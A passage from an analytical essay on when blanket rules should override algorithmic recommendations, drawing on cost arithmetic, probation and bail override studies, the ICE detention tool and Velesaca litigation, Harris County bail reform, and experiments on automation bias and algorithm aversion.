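Some arithmetic can show roughly when a rule deserves to win. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *q* be the probability that a recommendation is right, *H* the cost of rejecting a right one, and *C* the cost of following a wrong one. An overseer who follows every recommendation loses (1 − *q*)*C* per case on average. One who rejects every recommendation loses *qH*. A rule of always rejecting therefore beats always following only if

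(1 − *q*)*C* > *qH*.

Suppose the model is right 80 per cent of the time and rejecting a right recommendation does 10 units of harm. A rule of always rejecting its recommendations then does an average of 8 units of harm per case. If following a wrong recommendation does 20 units of harm, always following the model does an average of 4, so the rule is worse. If following a wrong recommendation does 50 units, always following does an average of 10, so the rule is better, even though the model is usually right.

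Dividing both sides by (1 − *q*)*H* shows that the rule wins when *C*/*H* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*), which is the odds that the recommendation is right:

| Chance that the recommendation is right | The rule wins if a wrong recommendation costs more than |
|---|---|
| 9% | 0.1 times *H* |
| 50% | 1 times *H* |
| 71% | 2.5 times *H* |
| 80% | 4 times *H* |
| 90% | 9 times *H* |
| 99% | 99 times *H* |

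The 9 per cent row matches the chance that a cardiac alert was correct when 1 per cent of the prisoners screened had the condition, and the 71 per cent row matches the chance when 20 per cent had it. A rule could therefore be justified for the same software in one prison and not in another.

An unnecessary hospital visit uses some money and an escort's afternoon, and carries a slight risk of escape. A missed heart attack is far worse. If the unnecessary visit is a tenth as bad, a rule against urgent cardiac referrals is justified only where fewer than one recommendation in eleven is right. A different model might recommend that a prisoner with a recent history of violence share a cell. His cellmate may die if the recommendation is wrong, whereas refusing a correct recommendation means the prisoner spends more time alone. A rule against such cell-sharing could be justified even if the model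 is right 99 per cent of the time, provided that a death counts as more than 99 times worse than the loneliness.

According to the rationing argument, even a correct referral does some harm when places are scarce, because somebody else loses the place. If *C* is 20, the rule does better than always following the AI's recommendations once the harm from a lost place exceeds 4.

A rule can also stop being justified without anyone changing it. With *H* at 10 and *C* at 50, the two policies cost the same when the model is right about 83 per cent of the time. If an update raises its accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, always rejecting costs 8.5 per case and always following costs 7.5. The administrator could not notice this from her daily work. Whoever maintains the rule ought to check the figures when the supplier updates the model.

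The average harm from rejecting a right recommendation can hide a few very serious cases. Suppose 95 per cent of recommendations are routine, with an *H* of 5, and 5 per cent are urgent, with an *H* of 105. The average is still 10, so with *C* at 50 a blanket rule still causes an average harm of 8 per case, and always following the recommendations causes 10. But a rule that rejects routine recommendations and lets urgent ones through causes only 4.3, assuming the model is equally accurate for both. Overseers can apply this rule without exercising judgement, so long as the model labels urgent cases reliably.

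### The value of an exception route

Even when a rule beats following the model, a rule with an exception route may do better still. Suppose that running the route costs *k* per case, that it rescues a share *s* of the right recommendations, and that it never lets a wrong one through. It saves *qsH* per case, so it is worth having if

*qsH* > *k*.

In the example where the rule did better, always rejecting recommendations led to a loss of 8 per case, and always following them led to a loss of 10. An exception route that accepts half of the correct recommendations reduces the loss from rejecting by 4. If running the route adds 1, the total falls to 5. The rule's author could then correctly say that her rule was better than obeying the model, and a critic could still fault her for an avoidable loss of 3 per case because she allowed no exceptions.

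The value of the exception route depends on how many right recommendations it rescues. If doctors do not know about the route, as seems to have happened in Illinois, it may rescue only 5 per cent of those recommendations. It then saves 0.4 per case, which does not cover a running cost of 1. Such figures are a reason to tell doctors about the route rather than to dismiss exceptions as a waste of time.

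The assumption that no wrong recommendation gets through is optimistic. If the route lets through a share *w* of the wrong ones, it adds (1 − *q*)*wC* to the costs. In the same example, letting through 10 per cent of the wrong recommendations adds 1 per case, so the route still saves 2 overall. At 30 per cent it saves nothing. If the reviewers cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, *w* equals *s* and the route follows the model in some cases chosen at random, which is worse than always following the rule if the rule was justified.

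An exception route therefore needs reviewers with some skill at telling which recommendations are right. It may also favour prisoners who know how to ask, unless the system refers urgent cases to a reviewer automatically. Automatic referral also saves work, because nobody has to review the routine cases.

### What a policy did to a probation tool

Researchers have measured how accurately people override risk tools, but the main studies use data from before April 2020, which is old by the standards of AI. The tools mostly use simple scores to estimate the risk of future misconduct or harm to a child, and the decisions they inform differ from a medical referral. Only the studies of American federal probation separate overrides made under a policy from those based on an officer's judgement.

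Cohen and colleagues (2016) followed people for a year after their assessments. Almost all the overrides raised the person's risk level. Among people the tool rated as low risk, 4.2 per cent of those officers moved to the highest level were rearrested within the year, compared with 4.0 per cent of those whose level officers left alone. The rate was 32 per cent for people the tool itself put at the highest level. Those moved from low to high risk also had 3.1 contacts a month involving their officers, compared with 1.1 for the low-risk people whose level stayed the same. Officers were therefore spending about three times as much effort on people who turned out to be no more likely to reoffend.

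The larger study, published in 2020, measured how well the risk levels separated people whom police arrested within two years from those they did not. It used a score called the AUC. Pick one person at random from each group: the AUC is the chance that the arrested person had the higher risk level, counting a tie as half. A perfect tool scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Cohen and colleagues compared the AUC before and after the overrides:

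| Basis for the override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offender policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The sex-offender policy did by far the most damage because officers using it put 93 per cent of these people at the highest level. A scale that gives nearly everyone the same value cannot rank them, so its AUC has to be close to 0.5. Any blanket rule would do the same to a model's predictions. The other policies, which covered factors such as severe mental illness and persistent violence, usually raised people by only one or two levels and lost much less information.

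The comparison between policy and discretion is also rough, because officers again filed policy reasons as discretionary, this time in 36 per cent of discretionary overrides. More than half the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things the tool already measured, such as drug problems or a criminal record, so those officers were counting the same facts twice.

Extra supervision might have prevented some arrests, which would make the overrides look less accurate than they were. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was the same under the original and the adjusted levels, but it could not have differed, because both calculations count the same people's arrests. The 2016 figures are better evidence against this objection. The people whom officers moved up reoffended at almost exactly the rate for their original level, whether that level was low, low/moderate or moderate.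 If supervision had reduced arrests among people who were more dangerous than the tool estimated, it would be an odd coincidence for their rate to match the tool's estimate at all three levels.

Under the sex-offender policy, officers were supposed to start people at the highest level while they carried out a thorough review, then lower the level of anyone who was not dangerous. Both studies looked at people's first assessments, so they do not show how often officers lowered the level. The probation service later changed the policy so that officers now wait for the background investigation before they assign a level. This is probably better than relying on busy officers to reverse an earlier decision.

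Cohen and colleagues would still keep overrides. Officers who could not override the tool might supervise low-risk people intensively anyway, or enter false answers to get the score they wanted. A supervisor can at least see an open override.

### Parole officers, judges and hotline staff

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia, is more favourable to human judgement. The state's risk tool scored people from 1 to 10 and recommended one of three levels of supervision, which officers could override. The study examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were close to the boundary between two levels. It treated the assignment of officers as random and estimated the effect of overrides by comparing people assigned to strict and lenient officers. Moving people to stricter supervision reduced reoffending, and moving them to lighter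 supervision had no significant effect.

This does not mean that the Georgia officers predicted reoffending better than the tool, because closer supervision may itself have prevented crimes. But the person at greatest risk is not always the one who benefits most from help. A cardiologist, for example, might refer a patient at moderate risk before one at higher risk whom no treatment would help. If officers can recognise who will benefit, their overrides may be worthwhile even when they make the tool's predictions less accurate.

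The most careful evidence on case-by-case overrides comes from Angelova and colleagues' study of 37,855 bail cases, decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant. The judges rejected 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain. By law they had to consider a range of criteria, and could not decide solely on the basis of the offence or where the defendant lived. The study therefore tests individual judgement and provides little evidence about rules.

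Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone, so their cases showed how often defendants of a given risk missed court or were arrested again. The researchers used these rates to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

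Angelova and colleagues concluded that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a figure they repeated when they published the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. They also estimated that 69 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 40 per cent.

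The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to race and other demographics. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A rule would have protected defendants from that reaction, but it would also have stopped the best judges from using what they knew.

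Public pressure does not seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed.

The Allegheny hotline staff, who decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect, did better than most of the judges. The glitch in their tool let De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether the staff would follow mistaken scores. The staff departed from the tool more often when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The errors were often mild, so the staff were not just ignoring absurd scores. They also had information from the phone call, which may have helped them recognise families whose scores did not fit.

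### Who should decide on exceptions

The bail results give rule-makers a reason to be cautious about allowing exceptions. Schauer pointed out that a rule-maker and the official applying the rule can reasonably want different things. An official who has found a true exception has a good reason to depart from the rule. But the rule-maker knows that many officials who think they have found one will be mistaken, so she may reasonably want all of them to comply. If health service administrators are no better at recognising true exceptions than the typical judge in the bail study, it would be unwise to let them waive the rule whenever a case feels different.

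This does not justify the refusal in the cardiology case. The administrator had no hunch to distrust, because the model had marked the referral as urgent. She could also have passed the file to the prison doctor, who might have learned things from the man that the model didn't have, much as the hotline staff had information from the phone call.

The health service could build this into its rule by sending every urgent recommendation to a doctor within a day and applying the 60-day limit to the rest. If 5 per cent of recommendations are urgent and each review counts as a loss of 5 in the units used above, the reviews add an average loss of only 0.25 per case. The service should also record how often the doctors approve a referral and what happens to the patients they turn down. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the doctors are more like the hotline staff or the bail judges.

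## Risk tools and blanket policies in immigration detention and bail

If administrators keep rejecting referrals because of the 60-day rule, the health service can program the model to stop recommending referrals for anyone within 60 days of release. This would reduce the number of overrides without changing any decisions. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a similar change to the tool that recommends whom its officers should detain. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, officials set bail from a fixed schedule but did not change their risk tool, so anyone could still count how often they rejected its recommendations.

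Both tools were simple scoring systems, far cruder than a modern medical model, and the decisions concerned liberty rather than treatment. The judges considered only whether the authorities had decided people's cases lawfully, not whether anyone had shown deliberate indifference. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how a rule displaces a tool's advice than of how much blame an individual officer deserves.

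### How the immigration tool worked

American law requires ICE to detain some immigrants, such as those with certain convictions, while it tries to deport them. For most others, an officer may choose to keep the person in custody, release him on a bond of at least $1,500, or release him on conditions. The regulations require a person seeking release to satisfy the officer that he is not dangerous and will turn up for his hearings.

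In January 2013 ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide to guide that choice. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) explains how it worked. The officer first recorded any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy, serious mental illness or sole care of a child, and checked whether the law made detention mandatory. The tool then scored the person's danger to the public, mostly from criminal records in an FBI database, and their risk of absconding. The absconding score originally depended on factors such as family ties, a stable address, property, a work permit, a lawyer and years spent in the country. The tool converted each score to a low, medium or high rating, and the two ratings together determined its recommendation.

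The four possible recommendations were to detain without bond, to detain but allow release on a bond of a stated amount, to leave the decision to a supervisor, and to release. Someone with two low ratings would normally be recommended for release. The officer had to agree or disagree with the recommendation and give reasons for any disagreement. A supervisor then read the recommendation and the officer's response and made the final decision, normally within 48 hours of the arrest.

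Having two people review every recommendation is careful human oversight on paper, but ICE weakened it from the start. Evans and Koulish (2020) report in *Manipulating Risk* that during the national launch, ICE told supervisors they could override the tool based on existing local policies on detention and bond. Supervisors therefore had permission to make rule-based overrides before the tool had advised on many cases.

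### How the recommendations disappeared

ICE has said it judges the tool partly by how often staff override it. According to Koulish and Evans, this gave the designers a reason to make the tool agree with supervisors, whether or not the supervisors were right about the risk. Staff overrode recommendations more often for low-risk people than for high-risk people, so the designers narrowed the low-risk categories. A revision that took effect around the start of 2014 was meant to reduce these disagreements.

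ICE made the next major revision to the scoring in February 2015, to match President Obama's announcement in November 2014 that immigration enforcement would concentrate on "felons, not families", and on people who had arrived recently. The date of entry became the main measure of whether someone would abscond, and anyone who had entered without permission since 1 January 2014 could no longer be rated a low risk of absconding. Some offences, including drug possession, now counted as more serious. ICE also removed the recommendation of bond, and kept the recommendation of release only for people with two low ratings.

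Supervisors still had the legal power to set a bond, but they almost stopped using it. Among the New York cases that Koulish and Evans studied, ICE set a bond for 1,111 people in 2013, 559 in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. The software can't be held responsible for the whole decline, because supervisors also knew about the new priorities. Still, it is hard to see why the number would have fallen to one if they had been considering bond for each person.

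In February 2017, soon after President Trump took office, the Secretary of Homeland Security, John Kelly, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. The tool was still recommending release for people with two low ratings, and staff began to reject this advice much more often. The override rate for people the tool rated a low risk to the public rose from about 15 per cent in February to almost 40 per cent in May. In June ICE removed the recommendation of release as well, and the override rate then dropped quickly.

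Koulish and Evans conclude that officers had "trained" the algorithm with their dissents. The order of events supports this conclusion, as does ICE's habit of treating overrides as a fault in the tool. But Kelly's instructions could have caused both the overrides and the revision, in which case the overrides did not cause the revision. On either account, ICE had changed the tool by June to match what staff were already doing, rather than staff coming to accept its risk assessments.

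Koulish and Evans openly criticise ICE, and their data on 33,413 New York cases from 2013 to 2019 came from the New York Civil Liberties Union, which was suing the agency, so their account of motives deserves some caution. But the counts come from ICE's own records, and the change is very large. Before February 2015, ICE released 50 to 70 per cent of people with two low ratings. That fell to 30 to 40 per cent after the 2015 revision, and below 5 per cent after the 2017 one. The 2015 revision also made two low ratings harder to get, so the people who still got them should, if anything, have been safer to release.

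### What the 2017 change did

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that removing the recommendation in June 2017 cut releases by about half, from around 10 per cent of all decisions to around 5 per cent. Releases could also have fallen for other reasons, such as ICE arresting different kinds of people. Hausman therefore looked for a sharp break at the moment of the change, because the people ICE arrests in one month are unlikely to be very different from those it arrests in the next.

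After the tool stopped recommending release for anyone, officers followed its recommendations to detain at only a slightly lower rate than before. If they had been judging each case for themselves, they should have begun to disagree with it far more often. Supervisors, whose review might have caught mistaken detentions, also became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool to order a release.

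Officers may have trusted the tool's new advice as an estimate of risk, or they may have understood that headquarters no longer wanted releases and treated the advice as an order. Hausman's title favours the second reading, though his figures fit both. Officers who believed the estimate were mistaken about the evidence, while those who recognised an order were applying a rule. The release rate fell by half, not to zero, so at least some officers were doing neither.

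### *Velesaca* and the policy that ICE denied having

Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui Navarro, whom ICE had detained in New York, sued in February 2020 on behalf of everyone in their position. They said that ICE's New York office had refused release to virtually everyone it arrested since mid-2017. On 31 March, Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. He gave his full reasons in May, in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (also known as *Velesaca v. Decker*).

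ICE did not argue that a no-release policy would be lawful. It agreed that officers must consider each person individually, and insisted that they were doing so. Hellerstein therefore thought the dispute came down to whether the policy existed. Nobody had produced a memo or regulation setting it out, so the plaintiffs relied on ICE's own statistics. Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had analysed them in a sworn statement:

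| Final decision, New York | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 16% | under 2% |
| Bond set, all cases | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Detained without bond, low-risk cases only | 53% | 96% |

The low-risk group consisted of people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight. It contained 874 people in the first period and 322 in the second.

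ICE also said that the tool had been referring more cases to supervisors and that staff had been departing from its recommendations more often. It argued that leaving the decision "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel" was the hallmark of individual judgement. Hellerstein replied that neither fact explained why refusals had risen so steeply. A supervisor who refuses every case they receive has not shown discretion, and neither has an officer who overrides every recommendation of release.

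ICE also said that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in New York in 2019 were of people with a conviction or a pending charge, and that more immigrants across the country were missing their hearings. These would be good reasons for detaining more people if either figure had changed abruptly in 2017, but ICE didn't claim that, and the evidence showed that arrests of people without a criminal record were rising. A senior official in the New York office swore that the office had no such policy, but the judge concluded that the agency could not credibly deny what its own data strongly showed.

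He could infer an unwritten policy from conduct because other courts had already done so. In one case he cited, the Federal Communications Commission had applied a schedule of fines more than 300 times and claimed to have departed from it only eight times. A few exceptions don't turn a blanket rule into case-by-case judgement, so ICE could not defend itself by pointing to the 109 people it had released.

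The legal grounds were administrative. An agency must follow its own regulations, which here required individual decisions, and it may not abandon an earlier policy without acknowledging and explaining the change. These grounds are closer to the English rule against fettering a discretion than to the American prison cases. Hellerstein noted, however, that the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to use "reasonable presumptions and generic rules" even where they must make individual determinations. ICE could probably have told officers to presume that someone with a recent violent conviction was dangerous, provided that they considered evidence to the contrary.

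A careful officer might have refused to release Velesaca anyway. He had two drink-driving convictions, and an immigration judge refused him bond because of them in March 2020. Uzategui had overstayed a visa and faced a charge of petty theft, and he said ICE was not giving him the physical therapy he needed for a work injury. According to the complaint, immigration judges granted bond to about 40 per cent of the people who reached a hearing, but reaching one could take weeks or months.

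The injunction barred the New York office from applying any practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. By then the tool had not recommended bond for more than two years, so the order still allowed a restrictive practice.

### A settlement that left the tool unchanged

In December 2020 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the judge to enforce the injunction, and the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) complained that people in detention were still not getting the decisions the order entitled them to. The parties settled in March 2022. In the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022), ICE admitted no wrongdoing but promised not to adopt a policy of refusing release "without considering the individual circumstances in each case".

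The settlement required ICE to make an individual decision within 48 hours, except in an emergency, and required the officer to note the main considerations on a worksheet. ICE also had to send the plaintiffs' lawyers every worksheet each month, and a quarterly table showing each person's risk scores, the tool's recommendation, whether the officer and supervisor had agreed with it, and the final decision. The lawyers could not ask the court to reverse an individual decision, but they could use the worksheets as evidence that ICE was breaking the agreement.

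ICE agreed to tell officers about the missing recommendations but did not have to restore them. It instructed officers that the tool could now recommend only detention or a decision by a supervisor, that release and bond were nevertheless "always available on a case-by-case basis", and that the tool was "not the final decisionmaker". This may have made it harder for officers to say they did not know that release was possible, but they still had to remember that option in every case because their software never suggested it.

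The settlement does not seem to have worked. The plaintiffs returned to court in March 2025. They said that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which relied on a report by the legal news service Law360. Hellerstein ruled for them on 7 August 2025. He used figures for the whole period from the settlement to February 2025, when ICE released 0.8 per cent of people and set a bond for 0.4 per cent. He found that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way" since the settlement, according to Newsday.

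President Biden was in office for almost all of that period, so the practice and the limits on what the tool could recommend had both continued after a change of president. This suggests that a rule can last longer than the political decision behind it once an agency has built it into the tools it uses every day. It doesn't prove that the software kept the practice going, since the same managers and habits may also have stayed in place.

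The New York news site City Limits reports that the judge told ICE to agree a "compliance plan" with the plaintiffs' lawyers, one of whom said it wasn't clear what compliance would look like. The Bronx Defenders, one of the two organisations that brought the case, say in their statement *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* that monitoring will be extended by a day for each day that ICE fails to comply.

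Meanwhile the government has tried to remove the discretion itself. In 2025 it reinterpreted a 1990s statute so that anyone who had entered the country illegally, however long ago, faced mandatory detention without bond. The settlement protects only people whom ICE can choose whether to detain, so this rule would remove many of them from its protection. An officer applying the rule would have nothing to decide, so she would not be neglecting to judge the case. CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy* reports that the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in New York, rejected this reading in April 2026. The Fifth and Eighth Circuits had accepted it.

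### The bail schedule in Harris County

Maranda ODonnell was arrested in Houston in 2016 for driving with an invalid licence. Officials set her bail at $2,500 using a schedule that fixed bail according to the charge and the person's record. She could not pay and spent about three days in jail. She and others sued Harris County over its treatment of people charged with minor offences.

The county also had a risk tool. Staff from its Pretrial Services department interviewed people after arrest, scored them on a points system, and recommended whether to release them on a personal bond, which requires no money in advance. Hearing officers then set bail. They could accept the recommendation, adjust the amount or keep to the schedule.

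In *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2017), Chief Judge Lee Rosenthal found that hearing officers rejected 66 per cent of recommendations for release on a personal bond. They set bail at the scheduled amount, payable in advance, in about 90 per cent of cases. Many hearings lasted only seconds. County judges were supposed to review the decisions afterwards, but they changed fewer than 1 per cent of them.

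The judges in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues rejected 12 per cent of their algorithm's recommendations to release, so the Texas rate of two in three is very high. The rate alone could not show that hearing officers were following the schedule instead of judging each case, because the tools and the defendants were different and the officers might have had good reasons for their rejections. The stronger evidence was that their decisions kept matching the schedule. If they had judged each case, bail amounts would have varied, and some would have been below the scheduled figure because the person was poor.

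Rosenthal held that the county was violating constitutional rights to due process and equal protection. If two people had the same charge and record, one could be released and the other jailed because only one could pay. The county argued that requiring payment made people more likely to return to court, but she found no good evidence that it worked better than a personal bond for minor offences.

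In 2018 the Fifth Circuit agreed with most of this and required a hearing at which the decision-maker considers the person's circumstances, including ability to pay, and gives reasons specific to the case. It also narrowed her order, giving the county 48 hours instead of 24 to hold the hearing. Because the county handled around 50,000 such cases a year, the court did not require written reasons. Spoken reasons take less work, but they leave less to check later than the ICE worksheets do.

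Under a settlement that Rosenthal approved in 2019, a general rule now lets most people arrested for minor offences leave without paying bail or waiting for a hearing. Only those in listed categories, such as people accused of domestic violence, have to wait for one. The county replaced a rule that usually kept poor people in jail with one that usually releases them. Its hearing officers no longer have to assess every case, so they can spend more time on those where a mistake would be dangerous.

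The court appointed Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, to monitor the settlement. His reports describe many more releases without payment and broadly stable rates of rearrest among people charged with minor offences. This is encouraging, though a comparison over time cannot separate the effects of the new rules from those of the pandemic or changes in policing. The precedent has also weakened, because in 2023 the full Fifth Circuit rejected the 2018 panel's view that federal courts should hear such challenges rather than leave them to state courts.

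### What an override rate can show

The Harris County schedule remained separate from the risk tool, so the records showed a disagreement each time a hearing officer applied the schedule against a recommendation of release, and the plaintiffs could count these disagreements. Most disagreements of this kind disappeared from ICE's records in June 2017, because officers who applied the no-release policy were by then agreeing with the tool.

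An invented example makes the difference clear. Suppose that 100 people arrive whom the original tool would recommend releasing. One officer detains all of them because of a policy. Another considers each person, releases 40 and detains 60. The agency then changes the tool so that it recommends detention for all 100, and both officers make exactly the same decisions as before:

| Officer | Override rate before the change | Override rate after the change |
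|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy to everyone | 100% | 0% |
| Considers each person | 60% | 40% |

Before the change, the officer who did not assess individual cases had the higher override rate. Afterwards, she always agreed with the tool, and her conscientious colleague had the higher rate. An inspector who treated a low rate as a sign of good oversight would then favour the wrong officer, and one who treated a high rate as a sign of independent thought would have done so before the change. ICE's override rate for people at low risk to the public peaked in May 2017, when, if Koulish and Evans are right, staff were increasingly applying a policy.

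Recommendations that leave the decision to a supervisor are even worse for this purpose, because she cannot disagree with them and can therefore detain everyone without overriding any.

A better test is whether decisions vary with the facts that are supposed to matter. Before June 2017, the New York office detained 53 per cent of low-risk people without bond, compared with roughly 71 per cent of everyone in Hausman's data. Afterwards the figures were 96 and 98 per cent, so a low rating made almost no difference. This test can still miss a blanket rule that follows the ratings, such as one that detains everybody above low risk. It also works only if the ratings measure risk, and the 2015 revision had made the flight-risk rating depend largely on when a person arrived. Where the ratings are poor, an inspector would have to read the officers' reasons as well.

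A deployer can keep the disagreements visible by recording what the model recommended before any rule altered it. The quarterly tables in the New York settlement did part of this by listing each person's risk scores beside the final recommendation. But ICE kept the right to change the tool, and if a column disappeared, it only had to tell the plaintiffs' lawyers.

Suppose the health service builds its 60-day rule into the cardiac model. The model still calculates that the man needs an urgent referral, but the screen shows "no outside referral", and the administrator clicks "agree". She has not made an override under the definition used for overrides. If the screen also hides the urgent rating, his lawyers will find it much harder to prove that she knew he was in danger, and they will have more reason to look at whoever ordered the change.

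An administrator who takes "no outside referral" as a finding about the man's heart has been misled, but she has less of an excuse if she knows that the model gives that answer for everybody with 40 days left. She has then learned nothing about his heart from the output, and cannot honestly say that the model had assessed him as healthy. ICE's New York officers have been in the position of the administrator who knows since 2022, if they received the instruction that the settlement required.

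## Automation bias and blame for disagreeing with a model

The health service could defend its 60-day rule by saying that administrators would otherwise approve whatever the cardiac model recommended. This defence has some merit, because people in experiments often accept bad advice from software. But mock jurors in other experiments tend to blame doctors who reject a model's correct advice. An overseer can err by trusting a model or by ignoring it, and she may risk more blame by ignoring it.

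### How people come to trust bad advice

People may follow wrong advice because they miss signs of an error, or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, and people with more favourable views of AI also corrected fewer.

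People also defer more when advice is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often than experts do. The prison administrator cannot read a heart tracing, so she would be at risk of deferring for both reasons.

A reliable model can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is presumably because people stop looking for mistakes when they rarely find any.

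They may also feel that checking is no longer entirely their job. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes automation bias as inappropriately transferring responsibility from the professional's judgement to the system. In a prison, a nurse might check a patient less carefully because the model has already screened them, while the model's supplier assumes that the nurse will catch any errors.

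### Measuring the bias

Someone who gives a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice might have been wrong anyway. To tell whether the advice caused the error, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the advice, then count how often people switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) credits this measure to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used a similar design with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed trials of seven or ten seconds each.

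After each first answer, a supposed teammate, either an AI system or a human analyst, offered a second opinion, and the participant could change the answer. Participants were told that the teammate either had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and its advice was randomly right or wrong. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

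Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Both percentages are based on totals that include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, they estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

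The cadets also changed their answers more often when their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it had not (4.6 per cent), whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they cannot prove it, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and much of the world learned about AI in between.

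Training does not remove the bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Those whose version of ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The bias can be much larger than it was at West Point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.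 The suggestions were simulated, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

### Algorithm aversion

People can also do harm by rejecting good advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

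Kahn and colleagues report that in the aircraft experiment, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, so aversion seems far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. They say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 cadet trials is close to the 524 or so easy trials with AI advice that the design would produce without that restriction (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4 of 9 conditions). The 44.4 per cent therefore seems to include trials in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it.

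Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI. The comparison with human advice is more informative. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with an AI adviser and 6.1 per cent with a human one, so they were no more resistant to advice from an AI than from a person.

Other research has found stronger aversion to algorithms, particularly after people see them make a mistake. An administrator who remembers one absurd alert might start to ignore accurate ones.

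### When a rule is a guard and when it is an excuse

Some rules protect people from bad advice. In experiments, people rely less on an AI's wrong recommendations if they must make their own decision before seeing them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls such measures "cognitive forcing functions". For example, a prison could require nurses to record their own view of every patient with chest pain before the screen shows the model's advice. Even if this rule had no exceptions, a qualified person would still assess each patient.

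Warnings may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. But doctors could come to trust the traffic light too much.

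Explanations prevent over-reliance less dependably. They reduce it when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone, but they can also increase people's trust in a wrong answer. This complicates Berz's view that doctors should have a duty to follow a model only if they can interpret its output. An explanation may make it fairer to blame a doctor for ignoring the model without making her any better at spotting its errors.

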